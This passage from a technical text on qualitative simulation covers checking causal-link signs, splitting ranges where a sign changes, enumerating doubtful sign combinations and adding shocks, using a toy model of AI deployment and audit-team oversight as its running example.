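Hosseinichimeh, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *From text to map*, describe a simple check on the sign of a causal link. Given a text in which delays make a product "less attractive" and reduce orders, an early version of their program wrongly put a minus sign on the link from attractiveness to orders. They then had the program test each link against four statements. The sign is plus if more of the cause gives more of the effect, or less gives less, and minus if more gives less, or less gives more. A person can use the same check, and if statements of both kinds seem true, the sign may change somewhere in the cause's range.

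Another way to find doubtful links is to ask a language model for the same diagram many times. *Evaluation and Review of Causal Loop Diagrams using Large Language Models* does this for a diagram of power-grid failures and scores each link by how often it appears. However, a model can make the same mistake every time, as GPT-4o did with falling quantities, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that a sign is right.

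No check of this kind shows that the text itself is right. A program that read the paper by Lai and colleagues perfectly would return a plus sign on the link from trust to controversy, a sign they chose by convention.

### Splitting the range where the sign changes

If an effect changes sign within its range, the modeller can add a landmark at the turning point and use M+ below it and M- above it. Suppose deployment first leads to more audit teams, but beyond a landmark TURN the company's influence starts to outweigh the public response. One function of this kind is

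$$q(D) = \frac{20D}{400+D^2}$$

which rises until *D* = 20 and then falls. With the linear restraint and lapsing, there are now two resting points, both with 4 teams. The one with 10 agencies is stable, and the one with 40 is unstable.

From launch, deployment peaks at just under 19 agencies after 20 months and eventually settles at 10. But if an emergency programme suddenly raised the number of agencies from 10 to 45, four audit teams would be too few to reverse the increase. Oversight would shrink and deployment would grow until it reached saturation.

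The modeller doesn't need to know the numerical value of TURN, only that the response rises before it and falls after it. However, the simulation then produces a longer list of behaviours and supports weaker conclusions. Oversight can now fall before deployment does, but from launch this can happen only if deployment has passed TURN.

### Running every combination of doubtful signs

When a modeller doesn't know which sign is right, they can simulate both versions and combine the outputs. The coverage guarantee then holds if either version is right. With *k* doubtful signs, there are 2ᵏ models to simulate.

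Suppose two signs are in doubt in the deployment–oversight model. Demand may rise with deployment because agencies copy one another, or fall because the most interested agencies buy first. More deployment may also make audit teams form faster or slower.

| As deployment grows, demand | As deployment grows, new audit teams | Resting point | Lasting cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rise | Always stable | Impossible |
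| Rises | Rise | Depends on the strengths | Possible |
| Falls | Fall | Depends on the strengths | Impossible |
| Rises | Fall | Always unstable | Impossible |

The combined output says nothing definite about stability. Some conclusions survive, though. In all four models, restraint still increases with the number of teams, so whenever *D*′ is zero,

$$D'' = -p'(R)\,R'$$

At a peak, *D*″ cannot be positive, so the number of audit teams cannot be falling. This holds in all four models.

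The number of models doubles with each doubtful sign, so ten doubtful signs give 1,024 models, each with its own tree of behaviours. If each link might also have no effect, that must be modelled as a third case, because M+ and M- both exclude a flat function, and the count rises to 59,049.

Many combinations of signs are duplicates when the question is whether the system is stable near a resting point. Relabelling a variable, for example by replacing trust with distrust, reverses the signs of all its links to other variables but leaves the sign of every loop unchanged. In a connected diagram with *n* variables and *L* doubtful links between them, only 2^(*L* − *n* + 1) combinations are distinct for this purpose. With five variables and eight links, that is 16 instead of 256. A single loop of any length needs only two models, one reinforcing and one balancing. The shortcut doesn't work for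 questions about saturation or withdrawal, because relabelling also swaps the ends of a variable's range.

Combining the results for the two signs doesn't cover an effect that changes sign partway. With constant demand, the model has at most one resting point whether *q* always rises or always falls, but it has two when *q* is the function with the turning point at 20 agencies. A modeller who suspects such a reversal has to add the split version as a third possibility.

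### Adding shocks and discarding models

Kuipers describes TeQSIM, an extension of QSIM that accepts statements in temporal logic about outside events. The modeller can specify how an outside quantity changes and set limits on when an event happens. For example, they could state that demand stops once during the second year and later resumes.

If shocks could be any size and last any length of time, almost any outcome would be possible, but limiting them can preserve useful bounds. In the earlier budget crisis, if demand returns within five months, *V* is still below 1.91. Complete withdrawal requires *V* to reach 2, so the system recovers.

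Lai and colleagues distinguish a shock to the current state, such as a sudden scandal, from a change in the structure, such as media coverage that makes controversies last longer. After a shock to the state, the modeller can restart the same model from the new state, but a change in structure may require a new model.

Later observations can rule out some of the rival models, as they did for the incident backlog. If the number of audit teams starts to fall after launch while deployment is still growing, and nothing outside the model explains the fall, that rules out both models in which deployment speeds up the formation of teams. In the two remaining models, deployment can never come back down.
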